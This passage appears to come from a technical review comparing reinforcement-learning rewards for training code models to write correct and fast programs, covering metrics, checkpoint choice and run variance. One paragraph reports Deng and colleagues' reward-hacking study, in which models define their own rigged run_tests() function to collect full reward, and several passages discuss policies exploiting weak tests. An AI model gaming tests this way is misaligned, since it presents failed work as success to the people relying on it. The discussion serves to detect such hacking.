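| Qwen 32B, correctness only | −1.1 | +2.3 | −3.4 |
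| Qwen 32B, correctness and speed | +16.2 | +5.8 | +10.4 |

All changes are in percentage points. Most of AutoVecCoder's gain in fast_1 came from correctness, and on SSE all of it did. But in the Qwen run with a speed requirement, nearly two-thirds of the gain came from speed. The run without that requirement produced correct programs more often but fast ones less often, a drop that pass@1 alone would not have shown.

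The speed terms for the one-epoch AutoVecCoder runs are too small to interpret. After the NSR epoch on SSE, 63 of 96 correct programs were fast, a share with a standard error of nearly 5 points. Even the 5-point rise in $s$ on AVX after five epochs is weak evidence, because its standard error would be about 3 points if all the tested programs were independent.

Two runs can also reach the same fast_1 in different ways. Jing and colleagues trained one model on correctness alone and another on running time alone, and both ended at 31.7%. The model trained on correctness solved more tasks but was fast on only 63% of those it solved, compared with 84% for the model trained on running time.

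The split and the average speedup of correct programs can both mislead, because they depend on which tasks the policy solves. As in the earlier example of program C, they can rise just because the policy stops solving hard tasks on which its programs were slow. They can also fall because the policy starts to solve tasks with little room for improvement. This might have hidden some real progress in the AutoVecCoder results on SSE.

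Comparing two checkpoints only on the tasks that both solve avoids this. Jing and colleagues use such a comparison between their trained and untrained models. For each shared task $k$, they divide the old running time by the new one to get a ratio $\rho_k$, and then take the geometric mean over $N$ tasks:

$$\Delta = \sqrt[N]{\rho_1\,\rho_2 \cdots \rho_N} - 1$$

In this comparison, a task that becomes twice as fast cancels out one that becomes half as fast. The number of shared tasks should also be reported, because the comparison leaves out every task the policy has stopped solving.

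Chambon and colleagues use a win rate on LiveCodeBench instead. From each model's 20 attempts, they take the program with the median speed among the correct ones, then count how often one model's program is faster than the other's. In their simulations of short, noisy tests, comparing two programs test by test identified the faster one more reliably than a time limit did.

### Other explanations for a rise and fall

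When correctness rises and then falls, the reward may not be the cause. Each alternative explanation below has its own check, and the first four checks need no new training.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | More programs per task from the saved checkpoints | The peak shrinks or disappears |
| Timing drift | Timing of all saved programs in one session | Only the speed measures change |
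| Weak tests | Hidden tests on saved training programs | Programs pass the reward's tests but fail the hidden ones |
| Code tuned to one machine | Timing on a second machine | The speedups do not carry over |
| Chance between runs | Several runs with different random seeds | The peak moves or is absent in some runs |
| Learning rate too high | A run with a lower learning rate | The reward also stops falling |
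| Reinforcement learning in general | A run that rewards correctness alone | That run declines too |

A natural first check on a surge is to sample more programs per task from the same checkpoint. The score of an unchanged model on AVX was estimated earlier to vary by about 3 points with one program per task, and this falls to about 0.7 points with 20. A surge that remains in the larger sample is a real property of that checkpoint, though another run might not reproduce it.

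Chambon and colleagues developed replayed evaluation to deal with timing drift. They sample 20 programs per problem from each checkpoint, and later shuffle the tests for all checkpoints and models together and run them in shared sessions, along with human solutions as a reference. A slow spell on the timing service then affects every checkpoint instead of only the one being tested. They also store the result and running time of every test, so they can change the speed threshold, time limit or drift correction and recalculate the whole curve without rerunning any tests.

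Drift in machine speed cannot easily explain a fall in pass@1, because a slower machine makes a correct program fail only if the program times out. In the AutoVecCoder speed-only run, pass@1 and fast_1 rose and fell together, so drift is an unlikely cause. If only fast_1 had changed, drift would be one of the first things to check.

Comparing three pass rates helps find weak tests: the rate on the tests that determine the reward, on hidden tests for the same training tasks, and on held-out tasks. If only the last two fall, the policy has learned to pass weak tests. If only the held-out rate falls, the policy's patterns work on the training tasks but not on other tasks. If all three fall, the code has become riskier on all tasks, or the updates are unstable. Li and colleagues describe the later programs in their speed-only run as both fragile and over-specialised, but report only the held-out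 rate, which is not enough to distinguish these cases.

Deng and colleagues use hidden tests to label individual programs. Each problem has a full set of tests, typically dozens. In one of their two environments, the prompt mentions a `run_tests()` function but does not show it, so a program can define its own version and earn the full reward by passing that. The team counts a program as correct only if it passes the full set and contains no such trick. A program that solves the problem but also defines a rigged test function counts as a hack, though it would look like a success on a plot of pass rates.

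Li and colleagues did all their timing on one model of Intel processor. Caches and instruction speeds differ between processors, so a policy can learn choices that help only on the machine used for timing. Rerunning the saved programs on a different processor would be easy, but it would mainly test whether the speedups carry over and would do little to explain why correctness fell.

### How much runs differ by chance

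The remaining checks need new training runs, and results from Deng and colleagues suggest that one or two are not enough. They recorded 325 runs across 33 training set-ups and noted the step at which at least half of a run's programs were hacks. For eight of the set-ups, they ran ten repeats each and repeatedly split these into two groups of five. The median step in one group differed from the median in the other by 23.5% on average. These models were exploiting correctness tests, not a speed reward, so the figure may not carry over exactly, but it suggests that the step at which one run peaks or declines is a poor guide to when the next one will.

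The variation between runs also depends on the stage of training. Chambon and colleagues estimated it from repeated runs, as the half-width of a 95% confidence interval around a single run's score. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the share of programs that were correct and among the fastest half of human solutions was uncertain by 4.4 points at step 5,000 and 1.4 points at step 10,000. The uncertainty for correctness alone was 1.1 points at both steps. A temporary dip in speed halfway through a run is therefore weaker evidence than a dip of the same size at the end. The interval for the difference between two single runs is about 1.4 times as wide as the interval for one run.

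Changing the learning rate can shift the curve without identifying the cause. Deng and colleagues found that the learning rate, the number of rollouts and the order of the tasks all affected when hacking took over. More rollouts per prompt could make it take over earlier, probably because a rare trick is then more likely to appear. Putting easy tasks first could have the same effect, perhaps because the hard tasks then come together later, when few correct programs compete with the trick.

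If the reward is causing the decline in correctness, a lower learning rate should therefore delay it, so the engineer has to train for longer before concluding that the lower rate has prevented the decline. The training reward helps to distinguish exploitation from unstable updates, which should usually lower both the reward and correctness.

Batch size is worth testing at the same time. When Chambon and colleagues used larger training batches, correctness improved by 10–25% across several speed rewards. Some of the loss of correctness in a small-batch run may therefore come from noisy updates that any reward would produce.

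The correctness-only control should have the same starting model, tasks, task order, tests and number of updates as the speed-reward run. If the control keeps improving while the speed-reward run declines, and repeated runs show the same pattern, the speed reward is the likely cause. If both decline, the shared settings are the more likely cause.

The AutoVecCoder experiment has no such control, but the run with the combined reward partly serves as one. It started from the same fine-tuned model and had no comparable fall, which makes a general fault in the tasks or tests less likely. The learning rate could still have been too high for NSR specifically, because raw speedups produce more extreme advantages within a group than the combined reward does.

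### Choosing a checkpoint

If a run peaks early, the engineer may prefer an earlier checkpoint to the final one. Jing and colleagues used the same rule for every version of their reward, choosing the checkpoint where the smoothed training reward peaked. This avoids using the test tasks for selection, but the checkpoint with the highest reward may not be the one with the best correctness. In the three-style model, the reward was highest at the end, when 43% of programs passed, while correctness had peaked much earlier at 72%.

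The reward used by Jing and colleagues is less exposed to this problem than a raw speedup because it is capped. But a correct program can still earn anything from 0.15 to 1.26, depending on its speed, so the average reward can rise even when the policy solves fewer tasks, if its correct programs become much faster.

Their smoothing also hides short events. Each point on the smoothed curve is 99% the previous smoothed value and 1% the new reward. If the reward jumped for ten steps and then dropped back, the smoothed curve would rise by only about a tenth of the jump. If the reward rose and fell steadily at the same rate, the smoothed peak would come about 70 steps late. An AutoVecCoder epoch has only about 56 updates, so the same smoothing would have hidden most of the surge around update 10.

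The training curves for every version of the reward, including the one based on running time alone, rose quickly and then fluctuated within a limited range without a lasting collapse. With the full reward, the smoothed curve peaked around step 1,552 and then declined mildly. The batch settings imply about 1,766 steps in total, so the peak came nearly 90% of the way through. Versions with one component removed peaked between steps 1,166 and 1,677.

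These curves show that the training reward did not collapse, which is weaker evidence than a stable pass rate would be. Jing and colleagues report test results only for the chosen checkpoints, so held-out correctness could have risen and then fallen during the runtime-only run without appearing in the paper. They trained each version with one seed and did not plot the share of groups with equal rewards. They also point out that a higher curve does not indicate a better policy, because the scales differ.

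The benchmark's 135 validation tasks, which are separate from its training and test tasks, would allow a safer way to choose a checkpoint. One could first discard every checkpoint whose pass@1 on these tasks is clearly below the best. With 20 programs per task and noise like that on SimdBench, a gap of about 2 points would be clear. One could then choose the remaining checkpoint with the highest fast_1 on the validation tasks and report its score on the test tasks.

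Choosing a checkpoint and reporting its score on the same tasks would exaggerate the result. A 280-update run with a test every 20 updates has 14 scores to choose from. If the policy did not change and each score had independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 5 points above the true value on average.

The choice of checkpoint can also change which reward appears better. Chambon and colleagues mostly compare runs after the same 10,000 steps, while Jing and colleagues compare each run near its own peak. Li and colleagues compare their two rewards at the end of the first epoch, after the speed-only run has declined. Stopping that run near update 10 might have kept much of the early gain and narrowed the gap between the two rewards.

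## Controlled comparisons of speed-only and combined rewards

In the AutoVecCoder experiment, the combined reward did better than the speed-only reward after one epoch. Four other studies also trained the same model with different rewards and tested the results on the same tasks, but their findings conflict. For assembly code, a gated speed-only reward did at least as well as a reward with partial credit for correctness. Rewarding running time alone produced far fewer correct programs for systems code and slightly fewer for competition problems. For GPU kernels, rewarding raw speedup hardly affected correctness but produced much slower code.

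### What a fair comparison holds fixed

As with the correctness-only control, the runs should differ only in the reward. They also need the same rule for choosing a checkpoint, and each reward needs several random seeds. Chambon and colleagues come closest, having trained every version on the same 1,000 or so problems for 10,000 updates and repeated some runs to measure chance differences. Jing and colleagues held the model, data and optimiser fixed but used a single seed. Wei and colleagues report one result per reward, as do Dai and colleagues.

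Models trained for the same number of updates can use different amounts of computing time, because timing programs takes longer than checking their answers. Chambon and colleagues found that adding the optimisation tests lengthened training by about 25%, so they also compared a model trained for speed for 7,000 updates with one trained for correctness on the original tests for 10,000 updates. The two were about equally correct, but 17.6% of the speed-trained model's programs were both correct and fast enough to rank among the fastest 30% of human solutions, compared with 7.7% for the other model.

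The average training reward cannot measure success, because the reward formulas differ in more than scale. For example, policy X might solve 90% of tasks but only match the baseline's speed, while policy Y solves 50% with a speedup of 2.

| Reward | Average for X | Average for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (1 or 0) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Gated speedup | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Combined reward (Li and colleagues) | 1.80 | 1.45 |
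| Four levels (Dai and colleagues) | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The reward formulas rank policies differently, so rescaling would not make their curves comparable. Measures such as pass@1 and fast_1, taken on the same held-out tasks, avoid this problem.

Comparing a speed reward with correctness-only training shows what is lost by rewarding speed. Wei and colleagues and Dai and colleagues compared speed rewards only with each other, so their results show only which of those rewards is better.

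### A case where speed alone did better

The main counterexample to the AutoVecCoder result is in the first version of Wei and colleagues' assembly paper, from May 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with PPO on 7,872 programs, once with each of their two rewards, and tested the resulting models on 200 other programs. The Speedup-Only reward is the gated speedup, while the Correctness-Guided Speedup reward also gives partial credit to programs that pass only some tests.

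| Model | Correct | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.0% | 1.10 |
| Correctness-Guided Speedup | 94.5% | 1.38 |
| Speedup-Only | 96.0% | 1.47 |

The difference in correctness is three programs out of 200, which chance could easily explain. The difference in speed is more convincing, because almost all of the 0.09 gap in average speedup comes from faster correct programs. The averages count every failed or slow program as a speedup of 1, so failing less often can also raise a model's average, but the three extra correct programs account for less than 0.01 of the gap.

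Wei and colleagues explain the result by saying that "correctness is not the bottleneck", since the untrained model already passed 61.0% of the tasks. That seems an odd description, because correctness rose by 35 points during the run. It would be more precise to say that the model passed often enough to learn from an all-or-nothing gate, without needing partial credit to find its first correct programs.

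The experiment is also a narrower test of combined rewards than the rewards' names suggest. Both formulas rank correct programs by speedup and differ mainly in how they treat programs that fail. Correctness-Guided Speedup multiplies the speedup by 5 or 10, so a correct program that only matches the baseline receives several times the reward of one that passes most of its tests. Wei and colleagues found that the choice between 5 and 10 had a negligible effect. The comparison therefore tests whether partial credit for failing programs helps, and in this experiment it did not.

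The later version of the paper keeps only the gated speedup and reports similar results, with 95.0% correct and an average speedup of 1.46. Its abstract describes a reward that "integrates correctness and performance speedup", but the formula is the one the first version called Speedup-Only, so a literature search for speed-only rewards could easily miss this version.

### Losses of correctness

Jing and colleagues found a much larger effect in the opposite direction. They trained Qwen3-32B on PerfCodeBench, a benchmark that covers six languages and consists of performance-critical tasks such as parsing CSV files in Go or sorting on a GPU. Each task has a slow baseline program and a fast reference written by an expert. The model writes its own program from a description of the task.

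Their full reward has two stages. A failed program earns more the further it gets, and a correct one earns more the closer it comes to the expert's speed. With $T_b$, $T_r$ and $T_c$ as the running times of the baseline, the expert reference and the new program, the share of the gap that a correct program closes is

$$g = \text{clip}\left(\frac{T_b - T_c}{T_b - T_r},\,0,\,1\right)$$

The program earns $g$, plus 0.16 if it beats the baseline and 0.10 if it matches the expert, with a minimum of 0.15.

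| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No program in the answer | −0.05 |
| Does not compile | 0.00 |
| Crashes | 0.05 |
| Runs but gives a wrong answer | 0.10 |
| Correct, no faster than the baseline | 0.15 |
| Correct, closes half the gap | 0.66 |
| Correct, matches the expert | 1.26 |

Because $g$ is a share of each task's own gap, saving a millisecond on a short task can count as much as saving a second on a long one. But the formula protects correctness only weakly, because the reward for a slow correct program is only 0.05 higher than for a wrong one. By the earlier break-even formula, code that matches the expert's speed needs to pass only about 4% of the time to get a higher average reward than slow code that always passes.

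The comparison included a correctness-only reward and a runtime-only reward, which Jing and colleagues call "a naive runtime signal". They trained a model with each reward for five epochs and tested it on 306 tasks from separate families.

| Reward | Correct | Faster than baseline | At least as fast as expert | Share of correct programs that do not beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 11.1% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 26.5% |
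| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 17.6% | 16.4% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 16.3% | 36.6% |
| Full reward | 54.6% | 46.4% | 25.8% | 15.0% |

Training only on running time more than tripled the number of correct programs, but correctness was still 12 points lower than with correctness-only training and 17 points lower than with the full reward. When the runtime-only model's programs were correct, they beat the baseline's speed about as often as the full-reward model's did. With either reward, 47% of correct programs matched the expert's speed, compared with 33% after correctness-only training.

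Jing and colleagues say that running time gives a sparse and noisy signal, because it is useful only once a program is correct and its scale differs between tasks. Sparsity must have been a problem early in training. If the untrained model did as badly on the training tasks as on the test tasks, at least 39% of its groups of eight rollouts would have contained no correct program. But a correctness-only reward gives no guidance in those groups either, and the model trained with it reached 50.0%. The gap between the two models is therefore more likely to come from groups with some correct programs, where the runtime reward depends on a single timing of each program.

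Their other runs cast some doubt on the size of the effect. Removing one component of the full reward at a time lowered correctness to between 39.5% and 40.5%, almost as low as with running time alone. Removing the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert does not change how the reward ranks programs, so it is surprising that the model solved 45 fewer tasks without it. Differences between runs or in the checkpoints chosen may explain part of this drop, and could also have affected the runtime-only result. However, a second run with all the components, which used GPT-5.4's programs as references where these were correct, reached 50.3%. Jing and colleagues write that their results "cannot establish component necessity".

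The full reward had a smaller advantage on EffiBench-X, a benchmark not used in training. On problems that both the trained and untrained models solved, training with the full reward made programs 3.9% faster on average, compared with 1.1% for training with running time alone. Correctness on the benchmark changed little.

On competition problems, Chambon and colleagues measured a smaller loss of correctness and gave better evidence of how much results vary by chance. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B using their stronger tests, once for correctness alone and once with each version of the raw-duration reward. The last row of the table estimates, from repeated runs, the largest difference that two single runs would usually show by chance.

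| Reward | Correct | And in fastest 50% | And in fastest 30% | And in fastest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| Running time, linear | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% | 3.6% |
| Running time, logarithmic | 42.5% | 21.2% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Chance difference (points) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The loss of correctness is about twice what chance would explain, while the gain in the fastest half is small enough to be due to chance. The gains at the stricter thresholds are roughly equal to or slightly above what chance would explain. With the linear version, the share of correct programs that ranked in the fastest half rose from 44% to 50%, so the model learned to write faster code. But it solved fewer problems, which cancelled out most of the benefit.

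The formula adds speed credit to correctness credit, so this is a combined reward. Halving a running time of a third of a second adds 0.017 to the linear version of the reward and 0.10 to the logarithmic version. If the pressure to make correct programs faster had caused the loss of correctness, the logarithmic version should have lost much more, but the two ended within 0.6 points of each other. Part of the loss may instead come from the credit that both versions give to wrong programs for finishing quickly.

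### A loss of speed

In the GPU experiment by Dai and colleagues, the untrained model, Seed1.6, passed 74.0% of the 250 KernelBench tasks. Pass rates after training were similar, at 96.8% with raw speedup as the reward and 98.8% with the four levels. The correct kernels' average speed, relative to code from PyTorch's compiler, rose from 0.69 times before training to 1.25 with raw speedup and 2.11 with the four levels.

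The difference in pass rate is five tasks, which is close to what chance would explain, but the difference in speed is far too large for that. The four-level reward explicitly rewards beating the compiler, so it could be expected to produce more kernels that do. It also achieves a higher average speedup, which neither reward optimises directly.

A reward proportional to speedup gives a policy little reason to work on hard kernels. Improving an easy kernel from a speedup of 5 to 6 earns an extra 1.0, while improving a hard one from 0.95 to 1.06 earns only 0.11. Under the four-level reward, the easy kernel already earns the maximum, so improving it earns nothing more. The hard kernel moves up a level and earns an extra 1.0 if it already beats ordinary PyTorch by the required margin.

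The small difference in correctness would be stronger evidence that raw speedup is a safe reward if the model had only one attempt at each test task. Instead, it may take up to 200 turns, and Dai and colleagues count the best kernel it produces. A version trained to write a kernel in a single turn, without feedback, passed 77.1%. The paper does not compare the two rewards in that setting, where a loss of correctness would be easier to see.

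Rewards that emphasise correctness can produce little speedup. Tehrani and colleagues trained GPT-5 to write GPU kernels with a reward "not strongly optimized for speedup". Correctness rose by 33.3 percentage points, but the average speedup rose only from 0.73 to 0.81, so the typical correct kernel was still slower than the baseline. The average understates the progress, because the trained model also solved harder tasks with less room for improvement. The study had no run with a stronger speed reward for comparison.

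### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The studies differ in at least five ways that could affect the results: how often the model succeeds before training, whether it can fall back on a working program, how similar the tasks are, how large the possible speedups are, and whether wrong programs can earn credit. No study varies these factors together, so the explanation below is an inference from comparing experiments. The table shows two of the factors next to the results.

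| Experiment | Correct before training | Working program to fall back on | Correctness with the speed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly (Wei and colleagues) | 61.0% | Yes, in the prompt | As high as with partial credit |
| GPU kernels (Dai and colleagues) | 74.0% | Its own earlier attempts | 2 points below four levels |
| SIMD code (Li and colleagues) | 62.8% on AVX | No | Rose, then fell |
| Systems code (Jing and colleagues) | 11.1% | No | 12 points below correctness-only |
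| Competition problems (Chambon and colleagues) | Not reported | No | 4 points below correctness-only |

How well each model could write correct programs before training could explain most of the results in the table. When a model often succeeds, its groups contain several correct programs, and a speed reward can then favor the faster ones. Li and colleagues similarly argue that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning makes non-zero rewards more common and training more stable.

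Zheng and colleagues found a trade-off between slow and wrong programs only on problems near the limit of what a model could solve, and it also appeared with different random seeds. This is the most direct evidence that a model's competence matters. But competence cannot be the whole explanation, because the assembly and SIMD models started from almost the same pass rate, and only the SIMD model's correctness rose and then declined.

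A clearer difference between those two cases is whether the model can succeed by returning the working code in its prompt. The assembly model can return the compiler's output unchanged for a reward of about 1, or make small edits to it. Much of its initial ability depends on having this code. When Wei and colleagues removed it from the prompt, the untrained model's pass rate fell from 61.0% to zero, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model, fell from 58.5% to 16.0%. The SIMD model also sees a working function, but on SimdBench a copy without intrinsics fails, so the model has to write new code for every task and can make mistakes each time.

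Letting a model test and revise its code may offer similar protection, as in the GPU experiment. However, Zheng and colleagues found the same trade-off on hard problems in models that could run code in a terminal before answering. Feedback probably helps a model fix its mistakes on tasks within its ability, but helps less on tasks at the limit of that ability.

Both experiments used PPO and a gate, but raw speedup worked as a reward for assembly and not for GPU kernels. This may be because speedups vary far less in assembly.

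Similarity between tasks probably matters for the same reason. The assembly tasks are all short C programs, averaging 22 lines. Jing and colleagues say runtime rewards are weak partly because their scale differs across tasks, but they used GRPO, which normally rescales rewards separately for each task.

The gate seems to be the most important factor in the extreme case, since removing it led to complete collapse. It explains the milder results less well, because both GPU rewards had a gate and still produced very different speeds, and it is unclear how the SIMD experiment treated wrong programs.

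An experiment could separate two of these factors by training one model on competition problems in four ways. The prompt would either include a correct but slow solution or not, and the reward would be either the raw gated speedup or a capped version of it. If the working solution protects correctness, the raw reward should reduce correctness only when the solution is missing. If large speedups are the problem, the cap should help with both prompts. Five seeds for each combination would require 20 runs, each using eight GPU servers for about a day at the scale of the 7-billion-parameter runs by Chambon and colleagues.

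## Building a reward that keeps correctness

A speed reward can favour the faster of several correct programs only if the policy already writes correct programs, so choosing the starting model comes before choosing the reward formula.

### A starting model that can already do the task

Li and colleagues used their combined reward to compare reinforcement learning with and without the preceding fine-tuning stage. The table gives the results on AVX, and the pattern on SSE was the same.

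| Training | Correct, one attempt | Correct and faster, one attempt | Correct within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 2.8% | 20.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 16.9% | 7.4% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuning only | 62.8% | 35.6% | 91.9% |
| Both | 76.8% | 47.4% | 93.4% |

Reinforcement learning added 14 points of correctness after fine-tuning, but only 7.5 points without it. The failure rates in the last column may explain the difference. The untrained model failed all five attempts on 79% of the tasks, compared with 8% after fine-tuning, and the policy learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. Li and colleagues add that fine-tuning narrows the search to sensible uses of SIMD intrinsics, so reinforcement learning can compare fast programs instead of teaching syntax.

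Some of the benefit must also come from the teacher, the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the translations used as fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning doesn't make a bad reward safe, since the speed-only run that rose and fell started from the same fine-tuned model.

### Four ways to combine correctness and speed

Chambon and colleagues compared four ways of combining a correctness check with a speed check. In the simplest versions, each check has only two outcomes:

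- A collapsed reward merges the checks into one. A program earns +1 if it is both correct and fast enough, and −1 otherwise.
- A two-gate reward checks correctness first. A wrong program earns −1, a correct but slow one 0, and a correct and fast one +1.
- An additive reward scores each check separately as +1 or −1 and takes the average.
- A multitask reward uses only one check at a time, scoring some groups of rollouts for correctness and others for speed.

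The differences are clearest for a program that prints a wrong answer and exits at once.

| Reward | Wrong, slow | Wrong, fast | Correct, slow | Correct, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Two-gate | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Additive | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Multitask, correctness groups | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Multitask, speed groups | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Under the additive reward, a fast wrong program gets the same reward as a slow correct one. This does the most harm on problems the policy cannot solve. If a group has 15 slow wrong programs and one fast wrong one, the fast one has an advantage of about +0.94 under the additive reward and +1.9 in a multitask speed group. Its advantage is 0 under the collapsed and two-gate rewards. The additive reward also halves the penalty for breaking a fast program, from 2 points to 1.

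The next table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B after 10,000 steps. In training, a program counted as "fast" if its average rank against human solutions on the optimisation tests was within the fastest 30%. The scores come from the test problems, and the last column is the second divided by the first.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in fastest half | Share of correct programs in fastest half |
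|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% | 44% |
| Collapsed | 46.2% | 31.3% | 68% |
| Two-gate | 47.6% | 29.8% | 63% |
| Additive | 35.8% | 25.4% | 71% |
| Multitask | 30.3% | 21.8% | 72% |

The additive and multitask models did worse overall because they solved far fewer problems. Their correct programs were fast at least as often as those from models trained with the gated rewards. The collapsed and two-gate results differ by less than 2 points, which chance could explain. Results were similar when a time limit replaced the ranking, with correctness at 46.9% for the collapsed reward, 45.7% for two gates, 39.1% for the additive reward and 38.0% for multitask training.

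Chambon and colleagues suggest that multitask and additive training produce a policy somewhere between one trained only for correctness and one trained only for speed. The model trained only for speed ended at 0.0% correct, so a policy partway between the two would lose a lot of correctness.

The additive reward did much less harm to a stronger model. CWM 32B, a 32-billion-parameter code model from Meta, ended at 68.3% correct with the additive reward and 70.2% with the collapsed reward. The shares both correct and in the fastest half were 49.9% and 50.4%. This is probably because the stronger model solves most problems, so a fast wrong program is usually grouped with correct, fast ones that receive higher rewards, and it seldom ranks first.

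### Adding points behind a gate, and training in stages

Adding separate scores is harmless if only correct programs receive the speed points. AutoVecCoder's reward, for example, adds a speed term to a fixed base but multiplies the sum by zero when the program is wrong.

Afterburner, a 2025 system that repeatedly revises an existing program, comes close to this. As Chambon and colleagues describe it, its GRPO reward adds points for format, correctness and efficiency, and only programs with correct output earn the efficiency points. Training made its code more efficient overall, but the share of solutions slower than every human reference rose from 0.33% to 7.33%. These solutions are correct but slow. Some may solve problems the model used to fail, so the increase could partly reflect progress, but the two percentages alone don't show whether it does.

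Another approach is to train for correctness and speed in separate stages. Li and colleagues describe a two-stage method by Feng and colleagues (2025) that uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others. Separate stages avoid weighing correctness against speed in one formula. But a later stage that rewards only speed could undo earlier gains in correctness, so it would still need a correctness gate.

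### Why coarse rewards worked better

A two-gate reward can also give correct programs partial credit for speed. Chambon and colleagues tried rewards that rise in steps of 0.1 and rewards that rise continuously with a program's rank. They then tried raising the minimum reward for a correct program, which leaves less of the reward range for speed. Wrong programs earned −1 in every version.

| Reward for a correct program | Correct | Correct and in fastest half |
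|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| 0 to 1, in steps | 47.1% | 27.5% |
| 0 to 1, continuous | 47.6% | 24.3% |
| 0.33 to 1, continuous | 47.1% | 21.9% |
| 0.5 to 1, continuous | 46.4% | 21.4% |

Correctness hardly changed, but the finer rewards produced fewer fast programs. Elsewhere the paper gives 25.4% for the stepped reward, which does not change the ranking.

The team attributes this to timing noise. When they reran the same program, its average rank typically varied by about 3 percentile points. A continuous reward passes this variation on to the policy, so two equally fast programs almost never get the same reward. With a cutoff at 30%, a program whose true rank is 20% gets the full reward nearly every time. Noise matters only near the cutoff, where it can change the reward by a whole point.

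However, noise cannot explain all the results in the table. Narrowing the continuous reward's range from 0–1 to 0.5–1 shrinks the noise and the real differences in equal proportion, yet the share of fast programs still fell from 24.3% to 21.4%. A simpler explanation is that the finer rewards give too little credit for speed. Improving a correct program's rank from 40% to 25% adds 1 point with the cutoff, 0.15 with the 0–1 range and 0.075 with the 0.5–1 range. Fixing a wrong program always adds at least 1 point, and at least 1.5 with the 0.5–1 range. The 21.4% from that range is close to the 20.6% from training for correctness alone.

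A collapsed reward with steps also fits this explanation. It spreads correct programs over the whole range from −1 to +1, so each improvement in speed earns twice as much as in the stepped two-gate version. It reached 30.1%, close to the 31.3% of the version with a single cutoff. Stretching the continuous reward until a typical improvement earns as much as it does with the cutoff could separate the two explanations. If noise is the problem, the stretched reward should still do worse than the cutoff.

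### Converting speedup into points

Many tasks have only one baseline program and no set of human solutions to rank against. The reward then has to be based on speedup, with a limit so that a few enormous speedups don't dominate training. AutoVecCoder's tanh curve is one such limit. CudaPerf, the system in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026), instead takes the base-2 logarithm of the speedup and clips it to between −0.5 and 4.

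| Speedup | Raw speedup | tanh term | Clipped logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.99 | 2.58 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.99 | 4.00 |
| 60 | 60 | 0.99 | 4.00 |

A program twice as fast as the baseline already receives 91% of the largest possible tanh bonus, but only a quarter of the largest logarithmic one. The tanh bonus therefore suits tasks where the main aim is to beat the compiler at all. The logarithmic bonus keeps growing with each doubling of speed up to 16-fold, which makes sense for GPU code, where such speedups are realistic.

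The logarithm also leaves a stronger incentive to take risks, the size of which depends on the penalties for failure. CudaPerf gives −3 to code that does not compile. Code that compiles but fails some tests gets −2 multiplied by the share of tests it fails. In the earlier example, with a safe speedup of 1.1 and a risky one of 6, the risky code has the higher expected reward if it passes more than 47% of the time, assuming that failed programs fail every test. If they fail only one test in five, the threshold drops to 18%.

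This partial credit can also reward a nearly correct program more than a correct one. A kernel that fails one test in five earns −0.4, while a correct kernel that runs at half the baseline's speed earns −0.5. Slow kernels may well be common early in training, because the untrained model's kernels ran at about half the speed of the PyTorch code on KernelBench. Giving correct programs a fixed bonus of at least 0.5 points would correct this ranking.

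CudaPerf also lowers a kernel's reward by half the coefficient of variation of its running times, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. A kernel with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean loses 0.05 points, about as much as for being 3.5% slower. This discourages kernels with erratic timing, but it can also penalise a kernel for timing noise from the machine.

### Ranks and thresholds

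Ranking a program's speed against other solutions both limits the reward and adjusts it to each problem. A running time of 0.1 seconds may be excellent on one problem and poor on another, but a rank in the fastest 30% means something similar on both.

Chambon and colleagues compared 17 ways of calculating the rank. They chose to average a program's percentile ranks across the tests. This average varied by about 3 points between reruns, while strong and weak solutions differed by about 47. Ignoring the slowest half of the tests increased the variation to 5.3 points. Fitting a line to the growth in running time on harder tests was much less stable, because single measurements could change the slope.

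The method needs many reference solutions per problem. The training problems had a median of 66 ranked human solutions each, so one place on the leaderboard was worth about 1.5 percentile points. With only two or three references, a small timing error could move a program by a third of the scale or more.

The threshold also has to be strict enough to matter. With a collapsed reward, requiring an average rank in the fastest 80% gave 22.9% correct programs in the fastest half, barely above the 20.6% for correctness alone. Tightening the threshold to the fastest 50% raised this to 30.5%, and the fastest 30% gave 31.3%. Overall correctness was 46.2% in all three cases.

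Training a model for each candidate threshold would take a lot of compute, so the team first tested rewards in an offline simulator. It replaces the policy with human solutions, moving from slow ones towards the fastest, and looks up their stored running times. For each reward, it plots the share of solutions that pass as their quality improves. The ideal curve rises steadily along the diagonal, because a reward that passes nearly everything creates no pressure to write faster code, and one that passes almost nothing gives the policy too few successes to learn from.

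The team compared the simulator with 20 real training runs of the 7-billion-parameter model. Models trained with rewards whose curves were further from the diagonal tended to write fewer correct programs that ranked in the fastest 30% (rank correlation −0.83). The distance from the diagonal had a correlation of −0.29 with correctness alone, which was not statistically significant. The simulator can therefore rule out thresholds that are clearly too loose or too strict, but it cannot predict whether a reward will damage correctness.

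### Changes to GRPO

Early in one run, around 40–50% of groups had zero advantage, so Chambon and colleagues changed GRPO to reduce that share and to handle noisy timings.

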